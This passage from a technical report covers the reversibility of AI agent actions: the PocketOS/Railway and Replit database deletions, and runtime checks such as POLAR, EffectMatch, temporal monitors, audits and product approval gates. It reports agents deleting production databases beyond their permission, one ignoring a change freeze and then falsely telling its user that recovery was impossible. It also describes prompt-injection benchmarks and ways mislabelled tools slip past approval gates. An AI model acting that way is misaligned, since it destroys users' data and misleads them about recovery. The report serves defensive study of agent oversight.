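A call to close a tab can be fully recoverable or lose the whole draft, and it is impossible to tell which from the call alone. The outcome depends partly on the author of the web page, who has no part in writing the tool's label. The draft registry places closing the browser in R3 (hard to recover), while the assisted reviewer chose R4 (irreversible), but neither class fits every row of the table. An empty text box also doesn't prove that the draft is permanently lost.

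The differences between browsers are weaker evidence than the differences between editors. Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari through its normal desktop interface but ran the other two browsers without a visible window. They also used different profiles and methods of entering text, so Safari itself may not have caused the empty boxes.

All these experiments used made-up files and data, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. A result of four out of four means that four nearly identical files behaved alike, and can't be used to estimate how often recovery works elsewhere. The later edits were always complete before the undo began. On a shared system, a colleague might save a change after a guarded restore has checked the file but before it writes, and the restore could then overwrite that change. The tests also excluded crashes, changed permissions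 and expired backups.

### PocketOS and Railway

A more consequential deletion took place in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the account that PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted online. Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. While trying to fix the mismatch, it deleted the company's production database with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it.

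According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume, the storage that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens restricted to one project or environment, and a token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent intended.

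At the time, when a user deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and the user could cancel it. Railway deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the request through the API, the interface for other software. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the company explained that the 48-hour window in its documentation on volumes covered only the dashboard. Its API documentation included the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

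Both statements were accurate, but a single label on "delete a volume" would have been wrong for one of the two routes. Someone who knew only the dashboard could reasonably have believed that every deletion allowed two days to reconsider. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not read Railway's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced it afterwards and it may be plausible without being true. Still, even a correct warning label has no effect if neither the agent nor its software checks it.

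A tool annotation would probably not have helped either, because the request went directly to Railway's API and bypassed the predefined tools on Railway's MCP server. A client that relied on those tools' annotations would have had nothing to check.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway at first indicated to Crane that it could not recover the database or any backups. Deleting the volume had also made the backups appear unavailable in the dashboard. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up any backups, and on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Techzine reported that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered, but both Railway and Crane contradict this.

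Railway could undo the deletion but Crane could not, so whether it was reversible depended on the principal. It was R3 for the customer in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, although it looked irreversible for more than a day.

Restoring the database also reversed only the deletion. Techzine describes hours of disruption, during which people had to reconstruct missing bookings by hand. Any bookings people entered elsewhere during that time would be legitimate work done after the deletion, and the restored database would not contain them. Railway's account does not explain how PocketOS combined these bookings with the restored data.

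Railway then changed its API so that volume deletions wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that the company also delays deleting the backups. The same call with the same arguments became recoverable within days, without any change to an agent or its client, so a label that was accurate in April would have overstated the danger in May.

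The new window applies only when a volume is deleted, but the data on it can be destroyed in other ways. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on the forum, a customer had erased data with a command inside the database and asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. Although the data is missing for the customer in both cases, the reply called them "two very different scenarios" because deleting a volume is an event in Railway's own infrastructure.

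### The Replit agent's false claim

In the PocketOS case, people underestimated what Railway could recover. An agent's own statement had led to the same kind of underestimate in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building applications. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes at the time.

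The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him rollback did not cover databases and all versions of his database were gone. He tried it anyway, and "the rollback did work", which disproved the agent's claim that he could not get the data back.

Replit had let users move back through a project's history for about two months, since announcing the feature in May (Replit, 2025). According to *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), each checkpoint recorded the state of the database along with the code, and Neon, which supplied the databases, typically kept the history for up to seven days. Users could also preview an old checkpoint on a separate branch of the database to check whether the data was there without touching the live copy.

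It is unclear why the agent made the claim. Lemkin thought it might have invented the answer or not known what options were available. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation at the time said rollbacks reverse database changes, so Lemkin could have checked. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

Before an action, a false claim of irreversibility usually leads to one unnecessary question. After a deletion, it can lead to permanent data loss, because a user who believes the data is gone may not try to recover it before the seven days have passed. An agent's report that recovery is impossible therefore needs as much checking as a report that it is easy.

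Replit has since changed its rules. Its data recovery page states that rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the production database. The agent's remark about rollback would now be correct for production data, but its conclusion would still be false, because users can separately restore the production database to any second within a set period, seven days by default. Replit's page on checkpoints and rollbacks states that a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects it. The data recovery page lists the development database among the things a rollback restores and doesn't mention this choice, so it is worth reading the confirmation dialog before rolling back.

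Restoring production data in this way is a whole-snapshot restore on a larger scale. It replaces the live data with an earlier version, which removes the mistake but also any orders or messages that arrived after the chosen moment. According to Replit, the user can then restore to an even earlier point but can't return to a later one. The user may therefore be unable to undo the recovery, and an agent with permission to start one could cause the kind of loss that the recovery was meant to repair.

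### Why the incidents give no failure rate

A single case can refute a general statement, such as "deletions on this platform can be undone for two days", but it cannot show how often such statements are false. Measuring that would require sampling labelled calls without regard to how they turned out, then checking what each call changed and whether the promised recovery worked. Nobody knows how many deletions agents carried out in the same months without trouble, or how many losses never became public. Both incidents became news partly because a company founder described them to a large audience as they unfolded.

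The two incidents are also only indirect evidence about safety labels, because no one reported in either case that a client had skipped a confirmation because of a false label. The PocketOS agent called an API directly, and the Replit agent disregarded an instruction. The incidents show how facts that a label would have to state can vary by route or go unnoticed, but they do not show that a better label would have prevented either loss.

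The accounts are incomplete and sometimes conflict. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", but his own post credits the rollback feature. Crane and Railway each had an interest in how readers divided the blame, but they agree on the central facts that the API deleted the volume immediately and that the data was recovered.

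### What an agent's own checkpoint leaves out

Replit's rollback worked for Lemkin because the checkpoint included the database. Many agent programs save narrower checkpoints, which may hold only the conversation, the agent's working notes and some files. Restoring one returns those items to an earlier state but doesn't undo changes to a bank account, a mailbox or any other system outside the checkpoint.

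According to Anthropic, the rewind function in its coding agent, Claude Code, restores changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. It does not restore changes made by shell commands, so a file the agent empties with a shell command stays empty after a rewind. It also usually misses edits by subagents, which are other agents that do part of the work. The saved copies last about 30 days by default, and Anthropic recommends a version control system such as Git for permanent history.

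Restoring a checkpoint can make matters worse when an agent uses outside services. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays an invoice and then crashes. Its software restores the checkpoint and resumes the task. The money has left the account, but the agent's record of the payment is gone, so it pays the invoice again.

The usual safeguard is a reference number that lets the bank recognise a duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* why this may fail for agents. An ordinary program resends an identical request when it retries, but a language model writes the request anew and may include a different reference number, so the bank treats the payment as new. Even if the payment tool's `idempotentHint` is true, the second payment could still go through because the arguments have changed.

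According to *Rewind sessions for agents*, a documentation page for Google's agent development kit, the kit restores the session's own state, and the developer must restore any external systems the tools have changed. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports finding no general mechanism for making an arbitrary external change and saving the agent's checkpoint as a single step that either happens completely or not at all. Without one, a service can complete a payment before the agent's software has saved any record of it.

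Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible actions separately from the checkpoint, so that the log survives a restore and the software can compare each new request with what the agent has already done. They have not yet built or tested this system. The log could prevent a duplicate payment, but recovering the first payment would still require a refund from the recipient.

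## Checking the effects of an action as it runs

The recovery experiments tried to undo damage after it had happened, but software can also check an agent's calls while it works. This is called runtime verification, and it compares a run with a stated property, either as the run happens or afterward from its record. The record of one run usually can't show whether an action can be undone, so most of these checks address a narrower question, such as whether a call changed only what someone had approved. Other methods save a copy of the earlier state, so they don't need to predict whether it will be recoverable.

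What a check can do about a problem depends on when it acts.

| When it acts | What it uses | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Notes on which tools undo which | Refuse the call |
| During the call | A buffer or a copy of the earlier state | Restore that state |
| After the change, before it becomes permanent | The actual changes and the approved ones | Discard the changes |
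| At each call, with the history so far | The order of approvals and actions | Refuse the call or alert someone |
| After the run | The log and the resulting state | Alert someone |

### Searching for an undo before the call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) adapts the planning definition of reversibility to agents that handle customer service requests. Before the agent calls a tool that changes data, POLAR searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the change and scores that sequence from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, it blocks the agent's call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

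The search uses a description of the current state, which POLAR rebuilds at every turn from the database and the agent's earlier calls. It also uses notes about each tool, which a person, the curator, writes in advance. These notes contain five types of relation.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
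| Compensation | Another tool undoes it at a named cost, such as a cancellation fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool sends something outside, such as an e-mail | 0 |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the note, and the loss is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that the curator assigns to each kind of cost. The score of a whole sequence *π* is the score of its weakest step *u*:

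*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), over all steps *u* in *π*.

Suppose an agent wants to move a passenger to another flight, and the passenger could switch back later by paying the difference in fare. With an illustrative confidence of 0.95 and loss of 0.10, the step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so POLAR allows the change. If the agent also adds a bag that it could remove later, and that step scores 0.99, the score for the whole sequence stays at 0.855. If it also e-mails the passenger a travel certificate, that step scores 0, and the score for the whole sequence drops to 0.

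The score combines the curator's confidence in an undo with how much the undo loses, and a user might want to keep these apart. An exact undo that the curator is 80% sure about scores 0.80, and so does an undo that the curator is sure about but that loses 20%. The choice of threshold also matters a great deal in some domains. Kang and colleagues logged 996 decisions for which POLAR had at least one possible undo to score. In the airline domain, every logged decision had an undo scoring at least 0.50, but only 36.6% had one scoring at least 0.80.

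POLAR treats the sequence as a hypothesis about recovery and doesn't test the undo or simulate the state after the call. If the curator overlooks an irreversible effect, POLAR may approve a call it should refuse. The curator's notes are still declarations, although they contain much more information than a yes-or-no annotation and come from someone other than the tool's author.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, domain and method. They compared it with agents that had no gate and with a gate that used a second language model as a critic. They adapted the critic from InferAct, an earlier method that normally makes two model calls for each proposed change and considers the agent's previous steps. Their appendix contains a prompt that simply asks a model whether a call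 is reversible or irreversible, but the main experiment did not use it.

| Domain | Models that scored higher with POLAR than with no gate | Models that scored higher with POLAR than with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks. For example, Qwen3-8B's average task reward rose from 0.351 to 0.462. Rewards often fell for stronger models, and GPT-OSS-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. In retail, POLAR most often blocked calls for returns and exchanges, which it treats as external side effects even though customers may have good reason to request them.

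Task reward measures how well the agent completed its task, not how much harm the gate prevented, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. A further test suggests that the search for an undo may not explain the airline gains. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, and because the airline notes contain none, it refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in a separate run. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes might do better just by making fewer of them. The study therefore doesn't establish that looking for an undo is better than refusing nearly everything.

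POLAR has one clear cost advantage, which is that it makes no additional model calls when it decides.

### Buffers and snapshots

A runtime that keeps what it needs to undo a change doesn't have to predict whether the change is reversible. Metere proposes a transaction buffer for this purpose. When an agent writes to a file, the runtime holds the change in memory and leaves the original file as it was. The buffer commits the change if the operation succeeds and the runtime has logged it. Otherwise, it discards the change.

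Calls that cannot go through the buffer are handled more slowly. The runtime logs the request and gets a decision from whatever the operator has configured, which may be a person, a policy file or a remote service. It carries out the call if it is approved, and logs the result. All the entries for one call share an identifier, so an auditor can later connect an effect with its approval.

A snapshot, unlike a buffer, can help even when a mistake is noticed only after the commit. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) includes a component called Chronicle that takes a snapshot of the affected resource before the system overwrites or deletes a file, modifies a configuration or writes to a database. If a user or a monitoring alert later identifies the action as harmful, the system can restore the saved state.

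Chronicle takes this snapshot only for actions classified as destructive or irreversible. If that classification relied on the label of `tidy_folder`, Chronicle might not save a copy of the three recordings. Restoring a snapshot can also erase a colleague's later work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

Fokou states the principle behind Chronicle as "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." This is too strong under Waghmare and Sufi's definition of reversibility, which also requires that no outsider has seen the change.

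Snapshots and buffers don't work for effects outside the system's control. Like an agent's checkpoint, they can't recall a sent e-mail or take back a payment. Fokou acknowledges that actions on external systems may be impossible to reverse and recommends human approval for the irreversible ones.

A delay can move this limit a little. An e-mail program could keep messages in an outbox for ten minutes so that the user can cancel them, and Railway waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. Both actions are reversible during the delay only because they haven't fully happened yet.

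### Comparing actual changes with approved ones

When a person approves a call, carrying it out may have effects that the request doesn't mention. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a runtime that compares the changes an operation made with the changes the application approved. Where the system allows it, EffectMatch compares them before the changes become permanent.

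Their main example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a trigger, which is code that runs automatically when certain data changes. When the invoice's status changes, the trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch handles the operation as follows:

1. Before execution, the application specifies the approved changes, *A*. Here *A* has one item, which is that the status of invoice 4711 goes from pending to paid.
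2. EffectMatch runs the agent's command inside a database transaction and holds the transaction open. The command returns success, but the database can still discard its effects.
3. Recording code on the tables logs every write, whether it came from the command or the trigger. These records form the observed changes, *E*, which contain the invoice update and the new notification.
4. EffectMatch compares *E* with *A*, finds the extra item and rolls back both writes. The invoice is pending again and the notification is gone.
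5. EffectMatch saves the rejection. Programs that start later find it and do not begin the bookkeeping that depends on the payment.

If the agent had only read the invoice back to check it, it would have seen the correct status and missed the notification.

*A* and *E* are multisets, collections in which order doesn't matter but repetition does, so two identical notifications are different from one. The comparison gives one of three verdicts.

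| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The evidence is complete and *E* = *A* |
| Diverged | The evidence is complete and *E* ≠ *A* |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch cannot establish that the evidence is complete |

A "diverged" result isn't necessarily harmful, and the notification might be useful. An organisation whose database has many harmless triggers would have to include their effects in its approvals, or ordinary updates would fail. EffectMatch also treats a missing change as a mismatch, which makes its rule stricter than the one Shi and colleagues used for tool descriptions. Their rule allowed a description to mention effects that never happen.

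The application must supply *A*, and a separate observer must supply *E*. If the agent could derive *A* from its own call, it would be approving its own work. Each approval is valid for only one execution, in the state that existed when the approval was given. If the company blocks the supplier after someone approves the payment, the approval no longer applies.

A similar check could have caught the fault in `tidy_folder`. Suppose an application had approved moving 412 files to the bin, and the tool had first worked on a private copy of the drive. Comparing the changes in the copy with the approved action would have shown 409 moves and three permanent deletions while the recordings still existed on the real drive.

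A check that only counts writes to each table can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one person's name. To detect that difference, EffectMatch must also compare the values written.

### Certifying the observation boundary

An exact verdict is only as reliable as the evidence that *E* is complete. Before a protected command runs on a PostgreSQL database, EffectMatch therefore checks every route by which the agent's account could change stored data or send something out. Each route must have either an observer that records the effects or a restriction that blocks them. If EffectMatch finds a route with neither, it does not run the command.

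EffectMatch uses a separate, trusted database connection to read the account's permissions, the triggers and functions the account can reach, and any links to other databases. Restrictions on network access have to come from outside the database. The administrator decides in advance which tables to watch, including tables that the current approval doesn't mention. If EffectMatch had watched only the tables in the approval, it would have missed the notification for invoice 4711.

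Conditions can change while a transaction is on hold, so EffectMatch repeats the check just before the commit. In one test, the account gained permission to create temporary tables during the hold. The changed rows still matched the approval, but EffectMatch rejected the commit because its certificate no longer described the account.

Zhang and colleagues tried 21 configurations five times each, and the component accepted or refused each one as intended. The tests covered five kinds of boundary problem but did not cover everything that PostgreSQL and its extensions can do. The guarantee also depends on administrators leaving permissions and function code unchanged during the operation. A successful rollback can still leave a trace, because PostgreSQL does not reset the counters it uses to number new rows.

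Remote services are harder to check because few let a client inspect a change before it takes effect. With a payment provider, EffectMatch can build the request from the approval, include an identifier that prevents duplicates, and read back the result. If the reply is lost and the result remains unclear, the verdict is indeterminate, and EffectMatch blocks automatic retries and any work that depends on the payment.

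Zhang and colleagues tested reading back on GitHub with eight kinds of operation, five times each. EffectMatch detected a changed issue title in all 40 runs that had one. Reading the title back doesn't reveal who changed it, so the test shows that the title was wrong but not that the agent's request caused the error.

### What the EffectMatch tests show

The main experiments replayed recorded tool calls for shopping, customer support and travel tasks, then introduced faults such as missing or duplicated writes. They used two sources for the approved result.

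| | 206 public tasks | 12 public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the approved result | A saved run without faults | The request, starting data and business rules |
| Correct results that EffectMatch saved | 618 of 618 | 36 of 36 |
| Wrong results that direct execution saved | 492 | 117 |
| Wrong results that EffectMatch saved | 0 | 0 |

The comparison on 206 tasks shows that EffectMatch can detect departures from a known result across many kinds of task. It can't show that the known result was right, since a mistake in the saved run would have become part of the target. It also doesn't show whether an application could specify the result before anything runs, which a real deployment would require.

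The 12 tasks are better evidence on that point because Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved result for each one independently, before execution. In one task, a customer asks to cancel whatever part of an order has not shipped. The order contains a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case, so the approved result is to cancel the case, refund its price of 35 and leave the phone alone. When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result.

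Four kinds of fault on 12 tasks give 48 combinations. EffectMatch rightly accepted nine of these, in which a duplicated write left the final result unchanged. It rejected the other 39 in all three repetitions, 117 runs in total. A simpler safeguard that discards changes only when a tool reports an error accepted all 117.

These results show that the check works when someone has written a correct approval and the observer can see the relevant data. They do not measure how often the check would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the faults and placed them where the observer could see them. The researchers also wrote the business rules by hand. An organisation would have to do the same for each type of task, which may be more work than running the software. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary check inside the transaction could also reject an extra write if it had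 the same approved target and complete observations.

Another experiment shows why approval before execution can't replace such a check. It used 38 pairs of cases, and only one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. The information available before execution was the same for both cases, so any approver would have to treat them alike. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed eight pairs and withheld 30, which stopped 30 hidden effects but also 30 correct operations. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the evidence that distinguishes the two cases doesn't exist until the operation runs.

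The measured delays were small. Across 18 tasks, holding and checking the result typically took 4.35 times as long as direct execution but added only about one millisecond. These timings exclude model calls and delays at remote services. For a PostgreSQL operation with five changes, certifying the boundary raised the median time from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. EffectMatch also locks the watched PostgreSQL tables until it commits or rolls back, so other programs that need them may have to wait.

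### Rules about the history of a run

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events, which a comparison of one operation's effects does not cover. For example, an irreversible action on an object might require earlier approval for that same object, so that permission to delete one file doesn't let the agent delete another. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, express such rules in metric first-order temporal logic. This rule can be written as

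□ ∀*o* (irreversible(*o*) → ◆ approved(*o*)).

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀*o* means "for every object *o*", and the diamond means "at this point or an earlier one". A program called MonPoly reads the events in order and reports any violation. If the user approves deleting file A and the agent then deletes files A and B, MonPoly reports the deletion of B. A gate that sends each proposed call to MonPoly before running it could block that deletion.

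The logic can also set time limits. One rule required consent within the 24 hours before an export. In tests on logs that the researchers wrote themselves, an export 12 hours after consent passed, and an otherwise identical export after 48 hours failed.

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of this kind by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which instructions hidden in e-mails or other content try to hijack an agent. STAC contains chains of calls that seem harmless individually but lead to a harmful last step. The five rules required approval for destructive actions, payments, removing protections, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o.

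| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule reported a violation |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, at the harmful last step | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

These figures provide little evidence about the approval condition. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, and only six of the 483 STAC chains contain an explicit one. When approvals are never present, a rule that requires one reports every risky action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts. They also left the object's identity out of these five rules, so any earlier approval in the same chain would have counted.

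AgentDojo couldn't have contained approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The researchers also examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, and in 52.5% of them the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rule would catch.

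The monitor was more useful when the recordings contained relevant history. One rule reported a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. Reporting only these transfers, rather than every payment, reduced alerts on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Such a rule needs trustworthy records, because an attacker may be able to evade it by planting text that looks like account data. In the researchers' tests, accepting only data returned by a lookup the agent had actually made prevented this.

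Reporting a violation can prevent an irreversible effect only if a gate acts on the report before the call runs. On the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule reported a violation before the last harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%.

### How the monitor inherits a wrong label

MonPoly can check whether an irreversible action had approval, but something else has to determine which actions are irreversible. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by looking for words such as "delete", "cancel" and "purge". `tidy_folder` contains none of these words, so a monitor using a list like this could let the call delete the recordings without approval, even if the approval rule is sound and the monitor applies it correctly.

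The researchers checked their classification against 54 tool names they had labelled by hand, and it gave exactly the right class for 47 (87%). One early error occurred because the word list included "ack" as a sign of approval, and those letters also appear in "Slack". After correcting this and a related error, they repeated the tests with four different classifications, keeping the logical rules the same. Detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and alerts on harmless runs ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

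These numbers are for broad types of action, such as destructive actions and payments. None of the three sets of attack or safety records examined contains information about reversibility, so the study couldn't measure how often an "irreversible" label would be wrong.

A more reliable monitor doesn't solve this problem. VeriMon, a monitor with a formally verified core, found violations in the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. The agreement is good evidence that both programs applied the rules correctly. But both used the same classification of tools, so any mistakes in it would affect both results.

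### Matching the log with the changes afterwards

After a run, an auditor can compare what changed with what the log contains. Metere defines this comparison for a fixed set of objects, such as the files in a folder. It checks the differences between the objects' states before and after the run against the log entries for irreversible actions that the gate approved and the runtime recorded as successful. The run passes if each combination of operation and target occurs as often in the differences as in those log entries.

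Suppose the log records approved deletions of files A, B and C, but the files missing from the folder are A, B and D. Checking the missing files against the log shows that the deletion of D was not logged, but finding that C is still there requires checking the log entries against the folder.

| Mismatch | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A change without a log entry | An action bypassed the approval gate |
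| A log entry without a change | Someone forged the entry, or the action failed while the log recorded success |
| Both, with different targets | An approved action affected the wrong object |

The comparison doesn't include content, so if someone approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line, the operation and the target still match. EffectMatch can detect this when it compares values. The audit also doesn't detect an agent that reads private data and sends it out by a route the log doesn't cover. Nor can it distinguish the agent's changes from those of another program working on the same files.

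Comparing only the first and last states also misses temporary changes. If an agent creates an unapproved file and deletes it before the second snapshot, *D* contains neither action. Another problem is that *S* is defined to include only irreversible actions, so a reversible write that the buffer commits would look like an unexplained change unless the auditor also counts log entries for reversible writes. Metere's main test avoids this case because its agents only read files or make irreversible writes.

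Metere's paper reports 27,000 simulated runs, although its introduction calls the evaluation a sketch. Of these runs, 5,400 were clean and 21,600 contained one of four deliberate faults: a write outside the gate, a forged log entry, a silent failure or a wrong target. The audit passed every clean run and detected every fault. This is useful evidence that the program implements the definition, but all four kinds of fault produce a mismatch by definition, so the result doesn't show how often real agents cause other kinds of fault.

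In a second test, Metere used ten families of language models to generate harmful and legitimate requests. The runtime, which combined the audit with a scanner for sensitive data, caught 76.3% of 4,816 harmful requests and raised no false alarms on 4,908 legitimate ones. Metere says the missed requests were ones where the model had failed to produce a real attack. The test doesn't show how much the audit contributed, because it combined several defences.

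An audit of this kind can't prevent the action it discovers, but it can limit further damage if it runs often enough. Metere's design allows for a check between rounds that ends the session when it finds a mismatch. A passing audit also doesn't show that anyone can undo the changes, because a log that records a file's deletion will match the folder whether or not the file can be recovered.

### Tamper-evident logs

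Temporal monitors and audits both depend on records that someone might later alter. Metere's runtime protects its log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41, and anyone who can read the log can detect the change.

The chain makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who controls the log's storage could change entry 40 and recompute every later hash. To detect this, another party would need to have kept a recent hash somewhere the attacker couldn't reach. Metere's threat model excludes attackers who have compromised the log's storage.

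Protection of this kind seems uncommon in research on agents. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested records. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed other systems, and commercial products may protect logs without publishing the details.

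A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that was false when the runtime wrote it. If the runtime records a successful deletion that never happened, every hash will still match. Metere's comparison with the actual files can find that error if the files are within the observation boundary and nobody has changed them since.

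## How software uses the labels to decide when to ask a person

A log can reveal a wrongful deletion only after it happens, so approval gates let a person stop an irreversible action before it runs. Gates in current products combine labels with other information, such as a file's folder or a second model's rating of the request. How well they work depends on how often the labels are wrong and how carefully people respond when asked.

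### Rules in current products

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask. In the standard preset, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking. It asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs network access. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so these rules don't rely on how anyone has labeled an action.

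When Codex calls tools from connected apps and MCP servers, it always asks the user about a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post, describes an option added in July 2026 that lets Codex run tools labelled read-only without asking but makes it ask about all others. Users can also turn off every tool labelled destructive in a given app, according to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*.

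Claude Code, by contrast, requires users to approve each action manually unless they change the settings, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

| Product and setting | Runs without a question | Leads to a question or a block |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, standard preset | Reading, editing and commands in the project folder | Edits elsewhere, network access, tools labelled destructive |
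| Codex, "writes" mode for apps | Tools labelled read-only | All other app tools |
| Claude Code, default | Nothing | Every action |
| Claude Code, full auto-approve | Everything | Nothing |
| Cursor | Many commands, through allowlists or a sandbox | A model allows or blocks most of the rest |

The invented `tidy_folder` tool has both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` set to false. A gate that asks only about tools labeled destructive would let it run, while the writes mode would ask the user first. But it might not ask again if the software remembers an earlier approval. Vaughan reports that Codex lets users approve some app tools for the rest of a session and stores the approval under the names of the server, the connector and the tool, without the arguments. A user who approves `tidy_folder` for a folder of screenshots therefore also approves it for the project drive later in the session.

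Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. This reviewer may allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs enough evidence that the user authorised high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those the reviewer should block, so it must judge for itself whether damage can be undone. The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, so in the writes mode, a call to a tool falsely labelled read-only would reach neither the user nor the reviewer.

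A model's judgement can also vary from one attempt to the next. Cursor ran the same test cases repeatedly and looked for ones that its classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. A split such as six approvals and four refusals usually meant that the written policy or the prompt was too vague, and the developers made it more precise.

### How many applications ask at all

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. None used a model to check every action against the user's original request. The reviewer models in Codex and Cursor do something close to this for some actions, so a new count might differ.

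Approval is less common among applications in general. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examines 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect an agent to MCP servers. The researchers used a language model to classify the code, and its labels matched their own in 96.5% of judgements on 30 randomly chosen applications.

| Control | Share of applications |
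|---|---|
| Logs at least part of the MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Waits for the user's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither an enable switch nor an approval step | 20.0% |

The chat application NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0% of applications, is a log and an enable switch with no approval step. Users of these applications decide once whether to enable `tidy_folder`, probably before they know which folders the agent will try to clean.

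These shares are based on repository counts, so an application with ten users counts as much as one with a million. About 31% of the applications are developer tools or background components, where there may be no user to ask. Neither study distinguishes approval steps that use annotations from those that apply to every action. Yao and colleagues estimate that most destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, so when an agent calls one through an application without an approval step, no one is asked to approve the call.

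### How label errors become missed actions and needless questions

In this invented example, an agent makes 10,000 calls, 200 of which are irreversible, and the gate asks a person about every call labelled irreversible. The labels miss 10% of the irreversible calls and wrongly flag 5% of the others.

The software runs 20 of the 200 irreversible calls without review and asks the user about the other 180. It also asks about 490 of the remaining 9,800 calls. The user therefore answers 670 questions, of which 180 (27%) are warranted.

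In general, let *N* be the number of calls, *p* the share that is irreversible, *m* the miss rate and *f* the rate of false flags. Then

- missed calls = *N* *p* *m*;
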